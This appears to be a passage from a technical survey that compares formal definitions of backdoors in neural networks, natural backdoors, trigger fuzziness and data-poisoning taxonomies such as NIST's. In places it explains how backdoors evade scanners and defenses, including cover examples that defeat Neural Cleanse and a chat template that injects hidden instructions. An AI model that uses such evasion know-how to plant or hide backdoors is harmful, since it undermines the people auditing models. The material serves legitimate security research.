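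This second backdoor is easy to replicate. The attacker triggers it by adding the key to the input, so anyone who compares one triggered input with its original learns the key. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

A defender can sometimes neutralize a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyze a method that averages the model's outputs over noisy copies of each input. This averaging cancels the effect of changes to the input that are much smaller than the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can make larger changes.

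### Which clean model is the comparison?

To claim that a backdoor is undetectable, one has to describe what honest models look like. This is easy for the random first layer, because its weights come from a known distribution. But Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, point out that a pretrained model has fixed weights whose distribution nobody can specify.

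Their own attack on pretrained image classifiers adds random noise to the weights to mask the backdoor. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy version of the original, not with the original. The guarantee is therefore most relevant where an honest supplier would also add such noise.

Eggen and colleagues backdoored trained image classifiers by strengthening, in the final layer, a direction the network already used to tell two classes apart. They argue that a detector would have to distinguish two unknown distributions of weights, and conjecture that this is infeasible in practice. None of the five defenses they tried neutralized the backdoor without making the model unusable. This is evidence that the backdoor resists those five defenses, a much weaker property than undetectability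 as Goldwasser and colleagues define it.

### A game with one random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. Since it can be impossible to tell whether a model has a backdoor at all, their defender only has to judge one particular input when the model receives it. They define this as a game over a class F of functions with two possible outputs:

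1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F such that f*(x*) ≠ f(x*) and Pr[f*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for x drawn from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The defender gets a complete description of one function but never sees both. The trigger is drawn at random, even though real attackers choose theirs, because otherwise an attacker could take two functions that differ on one input and call either of them the original. It would then be impossible to tell from the functions themselves which one had the backdoor.

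The results depend on how varied the functions in F are. The VC dimension of F is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. With unlimited computing power, the best probability of success that a defender can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. Defense therefore works well when ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F).

The defender collects random inputs with the suspect function's own answers and learns a new function from them. The sample must be small enough to probably contain no altered answers. The defender then checks whether the learned function agrees with the suspect one on the input in question, repeats the process with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. Suppose F has a VC dimension of 10 and ε is 0.0001. A sample of 2,000 inputs contains an altered answer at most 20% of the time, and with enough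 repetitions the defender's overall error is at most about 1.5%.

This gives little reassurance about large networks, whose VC dimension can grow with the number of weights. In the traffic-sign example, the honest and backdoored models differ in clean accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, so they disagree on at least 0.2% of clean images. That is probably far too much disagreement for the guarantee to apply to a network with millions of weights.

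Christiano and colleagues also consider defenses that must run in a feasible amount of time. An efficient defense exists if an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in F from examples. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, some classes have no efficient defense, including the class of all reasonably small logic circuits. The attacker changes a circuit's answer at x* and then scrambles the circuit with indistinguishability obfuscation, so that no efficient test can detect the change. This is compatible with Kaneko's theorem that poisoned labels cannot give a backdoor cryptographic protection, because the attacker here chooses the function directly.

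Defense can also be easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If all inputs are equally likely, a change that affects very few of them can only occur after a long series of questions. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of going through 30 or more questions. The defender only has to count the questions and flag any input that goes through too many.

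### How much is the key worth?

An undetectable backdoor is of little use to an attacker if outsiders can produce the same effect without the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that the lattice-based backdoor by Goldwasser and colleagues has this problem, because an outsider can efficiently find stronger attacks than the key provides.

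Their July 2026 paper defines a backdoor by the advantage its key gives. The effect is also the opposite of the usual one: the key holder changes an input while keeping the model's output almost the same. If F is an honest model and F̂ a backdoored one, the definition has three conditions:

- The distributions of F and F̂, including all their weights, become arbitrarily close as the models grow.
- For any input x, the key holder can compute a different input x′ with ‖F̂(x′) − F̂(x)‖ ≤ δ₀.
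- Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find any two different inputs whose outputs are within δ₁ of each other, except with negligible probability.

The strength of the backdoor is

δ₁ / δ₀.

Suppose outsiders cannot bring two outputs closer than 0.01, while the key holder can always bring them within 0.00001. The backdoor's strength is then 1,000. Bogdanov and colleagues consider a backdoor meaningful only if its strength is greater than one.

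The first condition uses total variation distance, which is the largest advantage any test could have, even with unlimited computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues limit the advantage of efficient tests only, but they require it to be negligible, whereas Bogdanov and colleagues only require it to approach zero.

The main theorem covers deep networks that meet three restrictions. The first layer must compress n input values into a much smaller number, m, using weights drawn at random from a normal distribution and left unchanged by training. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range.

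To install the backdoor, the trainer picks a random list z of n numbers, each +1 or −1. The trainer then draws the first-layer weights, A, in a way that makes Az almost zero. Since

A(x + z) = Ax + Az,

adding z to any input barely affects what the later layers receive. Finding a comparable list from A alone would require solving hard lattice problems.

Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the theorem guarantees a strength of at least 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)), where β measures how much the later layers distort distances. The best possible test has an advantage of about √(m/n). If n is 10,000, m is 100 and β is 1, the strength is about 10²⁷ and the advantage about 0.1. Summing the squares of the first-layer weights is an efficient test with roughly that advantage, so the backdoor does not meet the stricter standard of undetectability set by Goldwasser and colleagues.

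The experiments go beyond what the theorem covers. For one demonstration, the researchers trained a network on small images of clothing, with n = 784 and m = 256. In the formulas, these values give a strength below one and a possible detection advantage above 0.5, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful. In another test, they used single layers with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. With the key, the length of Az fell below 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, while three search algorithms got no lower than 0.03. But the researchers made Az so small that the statistical guarantee no longer holds. It is still unknown whether efficient tests could detect such a backdoor.

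The key can also prove ownership. The trainer reveals z, and anyone can check that the model gives nearly the same output for z as for an input of all zeros.

### What the definitions presuppose

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) defines a backdoor attack partly by how the backdoor is inserted. The attacker applies a "patch function" to inputs whose correct label is not the target label t, labels them t and adds them to the training set. The attack works if some classifier fits both the clean and the poisoned examples without error. An attacker who produced the same classifier by editing its weights would fall outside this definition.

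Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, define a backdoor only by the network's behavior. An image classifier has a backdoor with success rate θ if some small stamp in a fixed position makes it give the target label to a share θ of test images. The definition does not consider how the classifier came to behave that way, so it can also apply to a network that nobody tampered with.

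Pham and Sun's definition lets a tester gather evidence that a network has no backdoor. If a stamp works on 90% of images, it works on all five images of a random set about 59% of the time, since 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. For each of many random sets, a program tries to prove that no stamp works on all five images. If it succeeds for clearly more than 41% of the sets, a stamp that works on 90% of images is very unlikely to exist. For one network that classifies handwritten digits, Pham and Sun needed between 95 and 188 sets for each target label whose count they report.

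| Definition | Secret | Trigger | Behavior on other inputs | Clean reference | Insertion route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | Not for a basic backdoor | A fixed set of inputs | Few errors | Correct labels | Any |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | A key | A small change computed with the key | Restricted only if the backdoor must be undetectable | Honest training, for undetectability | Any method open to the model's producer |
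| Christiano and colleagues | No key | One random input | Same as the original, except on a share ε | The original function | Any |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | A key | A change computed with the key | Nearly the same distribution of models | Honest training | Any method open to the model's producer |
| *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* | None | A patch function | Fits the clean training data | Correct labels | Poisoned training data |
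| Pham and Sun | None | One stamp in a fixed position | Not restricted | None | Irrelevant |

The definitions used by Goldwasser and colleagues and by Bogdanov and colleagues fall between defining a backdoor by how it is inserted and defining it by how the model behaves. Both groups assume that whoever produces the model also creates the key, but they don't specify the method. Their theorems are narrower, because in both white-box constructions the attacker tampers only with random numbers.

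All six definitions concern the model's outputs, so a backdoor that makes a network use more energy without changing its outputs satisfies none of them.

### Four test cases

The table applies the four main definitions to a backdoor planted by poisoning and triggered by a sticker, a watermark made of mislabeled images, the signature circuit, and a chat template that adds a hidden instruction when a phrase appears.

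| Case | Adi and colleagues | Goldwasser and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues | Bogdanov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker | Yes | Yes, with two classes; probably not white-box undetectable | Only if the sticker is random | No |
| Watermark | Yes | Only if the images are slightly altered ordinary inputs | Only if the images are random draws | No |
| Signature circuit | Yes | Yes; black-box undetectable | Not directly | No |
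| Chat template | Yes for the whole package, if the payload is fixed | Yes for the whole package, with two possible answers; not white-box undetectable | Only if the phrase is random | No |

The last column contains no "yes" because the July 2026 definition requires the output to stay the same, and all four cases change it. Bogdanov and colleagues construct a cryptographic backdoor that can serve as a watermark, but it works differently from these examples.

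The definition by Christiano and colleagues requires the trigger to be drawn at random, so it excludes an attack whose trigger is a yellow sticker chosen in advance. The attack would fit if every image carried one of a vast number of patterns and the random draw determined which pattern became the trigger. The circuit with odd-or-even checks also fits, since the attacker can write the secret list to match whatever input is drawn. The signature version fits less easily, because a random input is very unlikely to contain a valid signature. A defender who received a signed input along with the network could watch the circuit accept it.

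For the chat template, the answer again depends on whether "model" means the weights or the whole package. Only the package contains a backdoor, and a white-box test of the package can find the added instruction. Kaneko explicitly lets a white-box defender see system prompts and configuration data. A tester with only black-box access might also come across a trigger that is an everyday phrase, such as "please answer precisely", though not a long random one.

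Whether an attack meets the definition by Adi and colleagues also depends on its payload. The template that made models include the attacker's web address has a fixed target and worked about 90% of the time when the address was visible. It meets the definition if ε is about 0.1 and the "label" records whether the address appears. The template that called for any plausible wrong answer does not meet it, because T_L must specify the wrong answer in advance.

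## How does a backdoor differ from a shortcut or an adversarial example?

Ordinary training produces several weaknesses that resemble backdoors, and a definition based only on behavior, like Pham and Sun's, does not always distinguish these weaknesses from backdoors.

### Adversarial examples, universal perturbations and shortcuts

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually very slightly, so that a trained model misclassifies it. The attacker does not change the model, and computes the alteration from the model's weights or from its outputs on many queries. In the invented traffic-sign case, a faint pattern of pixel changes might make a model trained without tampering label one photograph of a stop sign "speed limit". The attacker would have to compute a new pattern for another photograph.

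A universal perturbation is a single change that works on most inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, define it as a pattern v such that

‖v‖ ≤ ξ and Pr[k(x + v) ≠ k(x)] ≥ 1 − δ,

where k(x) is the model's label for image x. The first condition limits the size of the change, and the second requires it to alter the label of nearly all images. To find v, a program goes through a set of images. Whenever the current v fails to change an image's label, the program adds the smallest extra change that does, then pulls v back within the size limit.

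On six networks trained on ImageNet, patterns that changed each color value by at most 10 out of 255 altered the labels of 78 to 94% of new images. A pattern computed for VGG-19 also altered more than half the labels given by each of the other five networks.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, cite an example from CIFAR-10 in which adding antlers to images of other things makes models more likely to label them "deer". A backdoor made by poisoning works the same way, except that an attacker put the shortcut in the data.

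### Two tests for a trigger

Gao and colleagues write that a universal perturbation may be viewed as a "ghost" backdoor, because it has a similar effect but exists in a clean model. They add that an attacker can choose any trigger, whereas a universal perturbation depends on the model, and that a trigger usually succeeds much more often, especially when the attacker wants one particular label.

The first test works well for BadNets, whose attackers could have used a sticker of any color. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) also uses everyday objects as triggers, while physical adversarial attacks need specially designed ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues let the computation determine even the wrong labels, and most images ended up with one of a few "dominant" ones.

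This distinction is less clear for optimized triggers, because the attacker computes them from the model, much like universal perturbations. In the bit-flip tests by Roy and colleagues, the trigger worked about half the time or more on an unaltered model. Universal perturbations have also become easier to direct. *CD-UAP* (2020) set out to let attackers control which classes a perturbation affects, which earlier methods did not allow.

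Backdoors and adversarial examples also overlap in their success rates. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor triggered by a slight warping of the image, and the trigger worked on only 60% of CIFAR-10 images with one network. Some universal perturbations succeed more often, though any wrong label counts as a success for them.

Here too, the success rate should be compared with that of a clean model. When Abad and colleagues applied their triggers to clean models, the target label appeared about as often as expected by chance.

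Goldwasser and colleagues make a different distinction for their cryptographic backdoors. Anyone can look for adversarial examples in an honest model, but using the backdoor requires a secret key. The backdoor also needs a much smaller change to the input, about d^ε for some small ε, compared with about √d for a natural adversarial example, where d is the number of input values. With 10,000 values and ε = 0.1, the changes are about 2.5 and 100, ignoring constant factors.

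### Natural backdoors in honestly trained models

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, looked for natural counterparts of 20 published backdoor attacks. By their definition, a model has a backdoor vulnerability if it is accurate on ordinary inputs but assigns a target label to most inputs altered in one fixed way, even though people would still label the altered inputs correctly. The definition applies whether or not anybody planted the weakness.

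A program cannot easily measure human judgment, so the researchers limited the size of the alteration instead. Depending on the attack, they measured size by the number of changed pixels, the amount of change or the change in visual style. A program then searched within that limit for an alteration that produced the target label. A result counted only if the alteration was no larger than the one in the corresponding planted attack.

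A search of 56 downloaded models that had been trained normally found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Three existing scanners found 24, 53 and 65. In one ImageNet model, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, less than 1% of the picture, made the model assign the target label to 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images. In a model that judges film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the verdict on 90% of the test reviews.

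Natural counterparts worked more often for some types of attack than for others. The table averages the best result from each of 20 CIFAR-10 models, so the figures for a typical target label would be lower.

| Type of trigger | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Half of another image | 99.95% |
| Small patch | 88% |
| Color filter | 68% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 32% |

The first figure is poor evidence of hidden weaknesses, because half of each altered picture actually shows something else. The figure for warping is low, and Tao and colleagues conclude that this type of backdoor does not occur naturally. A warping trigger that works reliably is therefore better evidence of tampering than an equally reliable patch.

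The researchers trace natural backdoors mainly to the training data. They computed triggers using three models and tested them on models with different architectures trained on the same dataset. Most of the triggers worked more than 70% of the time, which suggests that the models had learned the same superficial features.

### Ordinary objects as triggers

*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) uses "natural" in another sense. Its triggers are ordinary objects that already appear in public photographs, but an attacker still has to plant the backdoor by changing labels.

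One group of researchers wrote a program to save others the work of photographing trigger objects by hand. The program draws a network of all the objects in a dataset, linking two objects more strongly the more often they appear together. An object with many strong links, such as jeans, is a candidate trigger. The program then selects classes that often appear with the trigger but seldom with one another, such as guitars, motorcycles and umbrellas. The group gives a false label to the pictures that contain jeans and leaves the other labels unchanged.

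They tested this on Open Images, a large public collection, using jeans, chairs and wheels as triggers. On average, 68% of pictures with the trigger object got the attacker's label, compared with none in a model without the backdoor. Clean accuracy fell from 79% to 72%, a drop that a developer might notice if they had a clean model for comparison.

Four existing defenses did badly on these backdoors. Neural Cleanse, which searches for an unusually small pattern that produces a given label, identified the right label in only 16% of models. Another method, spectral signatures, flagged 65% of the poisoned pictures, but removing them and retraining lowered the attack's success by only 4% on average.

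The photographs are genuine, so checking them for edits would find nothing. Comparing the labels with the pictures could reveal the attack, because a photograph of a guitar beside a pair of jeans would be labeled as something other than a guitar.

### Can the data show which features are planted?

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a planted feature from a natural one. They pasted hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and kept the correct label, "cat". A model trained on these pictures was more likely to label pictures of other things "cat" if they contained a hat. A dataset could also contain many cats in hats without anyone tampering with it. An attacker might not even need to change the training data, because adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model label it "tennis ball".

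The argument relies on such examples and on the lack of any precise description of what natural image datasets look like. It concerns what someone can learn from the dataset alone, so a person who also had the original photographs could compare them with the dataset and find the added hats.

Every defense therefore has to assume something, and an attacker can try to violate the assumption:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
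|---|---|
| Poisoned examples form a separate group inside the network | An attacker designs them to blend in |
| The trigger has a certain size or shape | An attacker uses something else, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not help the model classify clean ones | Clean-label examples may help |
| Common natural features are enough for good accuracy | Some useful features are rare |

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average margin in favor of the training label on examples with a feature, when k other training examples also have it. The feature's strength is

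s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the effect of adding one more such example. If p training examples contain the trigger and each model trains on a share α of the data, the assumption is

s_trigger(αp) ≥ s_other(αp) + δ

for some positive δ and every other feature that appears in p examples.

The model should not respond to the trigger when trained with no poisoned examples, and it should respond reliably when trained with all p of them. The trigger's strength must therefore be high somewhere between 0 and p, but not necessarily at αp, where the assumption requires it.

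For each of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of the data to estimate how each example affected the others. The assumption held for seven attacks. It failed for the eighth, which poisoned 5% of the data, because half of the poisoned examples already gave the backdoor its full effect, so adding one more changed nothing. The assumption held for this attack too when the researchers trained each network on only 30% of the data.

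The researchers then removed the examples most closely associated with the strongest features and retrained. In all eight cases, the new models labeled 83 to 85% of triggered images correctly, compared with 11 to 76% before. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

The method looks for strong features, so it can remove clean examples if a natural feature is stronger than the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this because such a feature would itself make a better trigger. This is reasonable if the defender wants to remove weaknesses, but it doesn't help a defender who wants to know whether somebody tampered with the data.

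Later work gives some reason to doubt that triggers always stand out. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) finds that several attacks, including Narcissus and Grond, leave less prominent backdoor features in the trained network and resist defenses better. It measures prominence differently, so it does not test the assumption directly.

Abad and colleagues show that a planted feature can be easy to find inside a model for someone who already has the trigger. They averaged a network's internal features over clean images and over triggered ones, and called the difference between the two averages the "backdoor direction". Moving the features of 100 clean images along this direction raised the average probability of the target label from about 7% to nearly 100%. A natural feature such as antlers might have a similar direction, so this result does not refute the argument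 about data.

### How exactly must the trigger match?

A trigger in use often differs from the one in training. A camera may see a sticker at an angle, and *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* notes that Narcissus deliberately uses a stronger trigger after training than during it. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *BELT*, call an altered trigger that still works a "fuzzy trigger". They measure how precisely a trigger must match with a score called exclusivity:

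exclusivity = 1 − (‖δ_max‖ / ‖δ_b‖)^(r√N).

Here δ_max is the largest change the trigger can undergo and still work, δ_b is the largest change the pixel range allows, r is the width of that range and N is the trigger's size. A value of 0% means the trigger still works after the largest possible change, and 100% means only the exact trigger works.

An ordinary BadNets backdoor scored 0% on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, and 34% on a set of more varied images. This tolerance for inexact triggers helps an attacker who uses a physical sticker, but it also helps a scanner, which only has to find something close to the trigger.

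An attacker can make the backdoor more selective by adding "cover" examples to the poisoned data. These contain the trigger with 20% of it hidden but keep their correct labels, so the model learns to ignore imperfect copies of the trigger. With cover examples, exclusivity rose to about 84% on the first two datasets, and the exact trigger still worked almost every time. Neural Cleanse detected the ordinary backdoors but missed those trained with cover examples.

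The exclusivity score can overstate how exact a trigger is. When the attacker also controlled training, exclusivity on CIFAR-10 rose from 0% to 87%, but the largest change that left the trigger working shrank by only 18%, from 7.76 to 6.36. The exponent in the formula turns this modest reduction into a high score. The formula also uses only the most favorable change, and a smaller change of another kind might disable the trigger.

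Repairing a model against one known trigger may leave it vulnerable to others. Abad and colleagues searched for alternative triggers that move an image's features along the backdoor direction. After one repair method, the original trigger worked on at most 10% of CIFAR-10 images, but the alternatives still worked on 63 to 85%.

These alternative triggers are hard to tell from adversarial examples because the program computes a new one for each image. In tests on CIFAR-10 with one network, an ordinary adversarial search that ignored the backdoor direction reached the target label more than 99% of the time for three of the four backdoors, under the same limit on pixel changes. Abad and colleagues therefore warn that a high success rate does not show that a change uses the backdoor. They suggest that the strongest evidence would be a single alternative trigger that worked on many images and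 models.

### Intent, causal history or behavior?

A backdoor could be defined by someone's intent, by how the link between trigger and payload arose, or by the model's behavior. The table applies these criteria to six cases, two of them invented.

| Case | Did someone intend to install it? | What created the link? | Does one trigger work on many inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker attack | Yes | False labels from an attacker | Yes |
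| Faulty software mislabels pictures with jeans (invented) | No | False labels from an error | Yes |
| Attacker pastes hats onto cats | Yes | Edited pictures | Yes |
| Honest photographs happen to show cats in hats (invented) | No | A coincidence in the data | Yes |
| Natural patch in an ImageNet model | No | Ordinary training | Yes |
| Adversarial example | No | Ordinary training | No |

Intent matters for assigning blame, but the evidence for it is usually outside the model, for example in messages or access records. Intent also doesn't imply harm, since a model's owner may plant a backdoor as a watermark. Causal history is easier to investigate if the developer has kept the original data, the labels and a trusted copy of the weights. Behavior is the only criterion that someone can test with the model alone, and it groups the first five cases together.

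Scanning a model alone therefore cannot, in general, establish whether somebody tampered with it. If the attacker's hat pictures and the honest ones formed identical datasets, the same training procedure would produce the same range of models from both, and no scanner could distinguish the two cases. Exceptions include a circuit that checks digital signatures, which is very unlikely to arise from ordinary training.

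A comparison model helps only if its training data came from a different source. Two models trained on the same poisoned dataset can share a planted backdoor, just as the models Tao and colleagues studied shared natural backdoors.

The origin of a weakness may not matter much to someone deciding whether to use a model, because an attacker can exploit a natural patch as well as a planted one. The same repair can work on both. Tao and colleagues retrained a model on patches their search program found, which lowered the success rate of natural patches from 95% to 27% and the model's accuracy by two percentage points. But this kind of repair depends on finding a pattern close enough to the trigger. When Qiu and colleagues tried a similar method on CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate of an ordinary BadNets backdoor to 32%, but a version trained with cover examples still worked 99% of the time.

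## Where do backdoors fit in taxonomies of data poisoning?

Data poisoning predates neural network backdoors. According to NIST's general taxonomy of attacks on AI, by Vassilev and colleagues, the first known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and targeted software that generates signatures for detecting computer worms. In a 2008 attack on spam filters, the attacker put words from legitimate email into messages that the filter would learn from as spam. The filter then treated those words as signs of spam and blocked legitimate mail. The attack needs no trigger, because ordinary mail already contains those words.

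Researchers added backdoors to taxonomies of data poisoning that already listed other kinds of poisoning attack. Backdoor surveys, such as the one by Li, Jiang and colleagues, instead classify poisoning as one way to install a backdoor.

### Altering the input at test time

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 100 papers and divides poisoning into three kinds. Indiscriminate poisoning makes a model less accurate overall. Targeted poisoning makes it misclassify particular inputs, and backdoor poisoning makes it misclassify inputs that contain a trigger.

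They write all three as optimization problems. The attacker alters some training examples, and θ* stands for the weights that result from training on those examples together with the clean ones. The attacker's aims are:

- Indiscriminate: maximize L(V, θ*)
- Targeted: minimize L(V, θ*) + L(W, θ*)
- Backdoor: minimize L(V, θ*) + L(W with the trigger, θ*)

Here L is the loss, V is a set of clean images with correct labels, and W is a set of images with the labels the attacker wants. The indiscriminate attacker wants the model to do badly on clean images, while the other two want it to do well on them so that nobody notices the attack. The aims of these two attackers differ only in the trigger.

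Cinà and colleagues also use the trigger to separate backdoors from other poisoning, since only a backdoor attacker has to alter the inputs that the model receives after training. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* uses the same criterion to separate "training-only attacks" from backdoors, which attack both training and testing. It adds that access to inputs at testing lets the attacker change the model's behavior on a much broader range of them.

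In the invented traffic-sign case, a targeted attacker might want the network to label one particular photograph of a stop sign, z, as "speed limit". A method called feature collision starts from a real speed-limit image, x, and looks for a small change δ that minimizes

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(z)‖²,

where φ gives the network's internal features for an image. The altered image still looks like a speed-limit sign and has the correct label, but its features nearly match those of z. When the company trains the network's last layer on this image, the network is likely to label z "speed limit" as well.

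The attacker never alters the test input z but, as in many targeted attacks, has to know in advance what it looks like. The sticker attacker doesn't need to know which signs the network will see, but must be able to put stickers on them. Cinà and colleagues therefore list knowledge of the test data separately from knowledge of the model and training data.

Feature collision can also produce a backdoor if the attacker matches the features of images that contain a trigger instead of those of a single photograph.

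The test-time criterion works less well when ordinary inputs already contain the trigger. If an attacker mislabels every training image of a car with racing stripes, nobody has to alter a photograph at test time to activate the backdoor. Similarly, if requests for sneakers trigger a shopping agent's backdoor, ordinary customers supply the trigger themselves. Taken literally, the criterion would classify both as training-only attacks.

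They also resemble subpopulation poisoning, in which the attacker targets all inputs that share certain features. Vassilev and colleagues classify subpopulation poisoning as targeted poisoning, so the racing-stripe attack could reasonably be classified as either targeted poisoning or a backdoor. It is more clearly a backdoor if the attacker can also add stripes to a car without them.

### NIST's four classes

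The work of Cinà and colleagues inspired the poisoning classes in the NIST taxonomy. For "predictive AI", which includes classifiers, Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning broadly as attacks during the training stage and divide it into four classes:

| Class | Effect or method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | The model becomes less accurate on all inputs | Ordinary words in messages labeled as spam |
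| Targeted poisoning | The model gives wrong answers on a few chosen inputs | One stop-sign photograph becomes "speed limit" |
| Backdoor poisoning | The model gives wrong answers when a trigger is present | The invented sticker attack |
| Model poisoning | The attacker modifies the model, with any of these effects | A participant in federated learning returns a malicious update |

The first three classes describe effects, while model poisoning describes what the attacker changes, so the classes overlap. For example, when a malicious update in federated learning installs a trigger, Vassilev and colleagues call the attack "backdoor model poisoning".

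The overlap also affects the codes in the report's index. Backdoor poisoning is NISTAML.023. Model poisoning is NISTAML.011 when it harms availability, NISTAML.026 when it harms integrity, and NISTAML.051 when it comes through a supplier. A company that bought a backdoored classifier could plausibly report it under NISTAML.023, NISTAML.026 or NISTAML.051.

Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities. Five are things an attacker may be able to do: control the training data, control the model's parameters, control the test inputs, control the source code, and query the finished model. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction on the attacker, who cannot choose the labels of the poisoned examples.

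They write that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. But they also say that an attacker can install a backdoor through the source code, especially when another company does the training. Therefore, only backdoors made by data poisoning require control of the training data.

Availability poisoning is usually easier to notice than a backdoor because it lowers the model's score in ordinary tests. For the same reason, Cinà and colleagues consider it impractical for a hired trainer, whose customer would reject an inaccurate model. They mention one exception, "sponge" poisoning, which makes the model slower instead of less accurate.

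Poisoning does not have to involve a trigger. The NIST report describes three real poisoning incidents and doesn't mention a trigger in any of them. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. In the third case, which MITRE's ATLAS catalog of attacks on AI also lists, someone submitted altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal so that the service would misclassify that kind of ransomware. All three systems kept learning from new data after release.

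### Generative AI and the supply chain

Vassilev and colleagues treat generative AI separately. They classify poisoning there as a supply-chain attack because developers of generative models depend on outside data and models. For example, a dataset may be a list of web addresses, and an attacker can buy some of the domains and replace the content.

This part of the taxonomy first divides attacks into data poisoning and model poisoning, either of which can produce a backdoor. This is closer to how the backdoor surveys arrange attacks, but the boundary between backdoor and targeted poisoning is less clear. One example of targeted poisoning is a model that produces bad summaries when a request contains a particular trigger word, which would count as a backdoor under the definition for predictive AI.

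The list of possible harms has also grown. Cinà and colleagues knew of no poisoning attack on privacy in 2022, but the 2025 NIST index lists backdoor poisoning of generative models under both integrity and privacy. The NIST taxonomy includes "misuse", which means getting around restrictions on what a model may produce, as some backdoors do.

### What changed from the 2023 edition

The 2023 edition by Vassilev and colleagues, which NIST published in January 2024, already had the same four poisoning classes and six capabilities for predictive AI. Most of the relevant changes concern generative AI. The new list of capabilities for attacking generative models drops control of source code and adds control of the model, for example through openly available weights.

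The older supply-chain section began with flaws that let a downloaded model file run malicious code when opened, then briefly covered poisoning. The new edition replaces this with separate parts on data poisoning and model poisoning. Its stated scope is attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and it leaves attacks on the surrounding software to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies.

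The new edition also adds architectural backdoors to the backdoor poisoning class, even though they need no poisoned data. A developer who assumed from the class name that the evidence must be in the dataset would search there instead of in the model's architecture.

The index of codes is also new. Vassilev said in slides about the new edition that the index would help companies build products that check compliance. Such products would have the same overlaps between classes. NIST's page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues still lists the March 2025 edition, with a June 2025 note about an error on the first page of the index.

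### Does "model poisoning" include edited weights?

Model poisoning, as Vassilev and colleagues define it, appears to include backdoors added by editing a trained model. They describe it as an attempt to "directly modify the trained ML model", and they count inserting a trigger into a model as a way of controlling its parameters. Tanveer's edits to the finished Phi-2 model fit this description well.

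However, the same report defines poisoning as an attack during training, and Tanveer's attack begins after training. The main examples also involve training. In the Trojan attack, the attacker retrains part of a network. Most of the other examples involve updates in federated learning. In a supply-chain example, the attacker manipulates the random choices made during training.

Other authors draw the boundary elsewhere. Cinà and colleagues put the Trojan attack under backdoor poisoning, although their survey inspired NIST's classes. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes model poisoning as unique to federated learning and discusses the Trojan attack under backdoors in pretrained models. It also mentions an attack that adds a small malicious module to a network, but says this "falls outside the standard threat model" because it changes the architecture.

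In the NIST taxonomy, an edited model published for download fits most naturally under supply-chain model poisoning. Flipping bits in a running model is harder to place. It changes the parameters of a trained model, but it happens during deployment, and the attacks Vassilev and colleagues describe at that stage are evasion, availability and privacy attacks. They mention rowhammer, a technique for flipping bits in memory, as a way to steal a model rather than alter it.

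### Two overlapping sets

The simplest way to reconcile the two kinds of taxonomy is to ask separately whether the attacker altered the training data, including its labels, and whether the resulting behavior depends on a trigger.

| | Trigger | No trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Altered training data | Backdoor through poisoning: the invented sticker attack | Poisoning without a backdoor: the spam-filter attack, or feature collision aimed at one photograph |
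| Unaltered training data | Backdoor without poisoning: Tanveer's weight edits, or the detector that DeepPayload adds to a phone app's model | Neither: an adversarial example |

A few attacks are still hard to place. For example, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's malicious loss code creates its triggered examples only in memory. This attack belongs in the top left if "training data" means everything the model learns from, and in the bottom left if it means only the files the developer collected.

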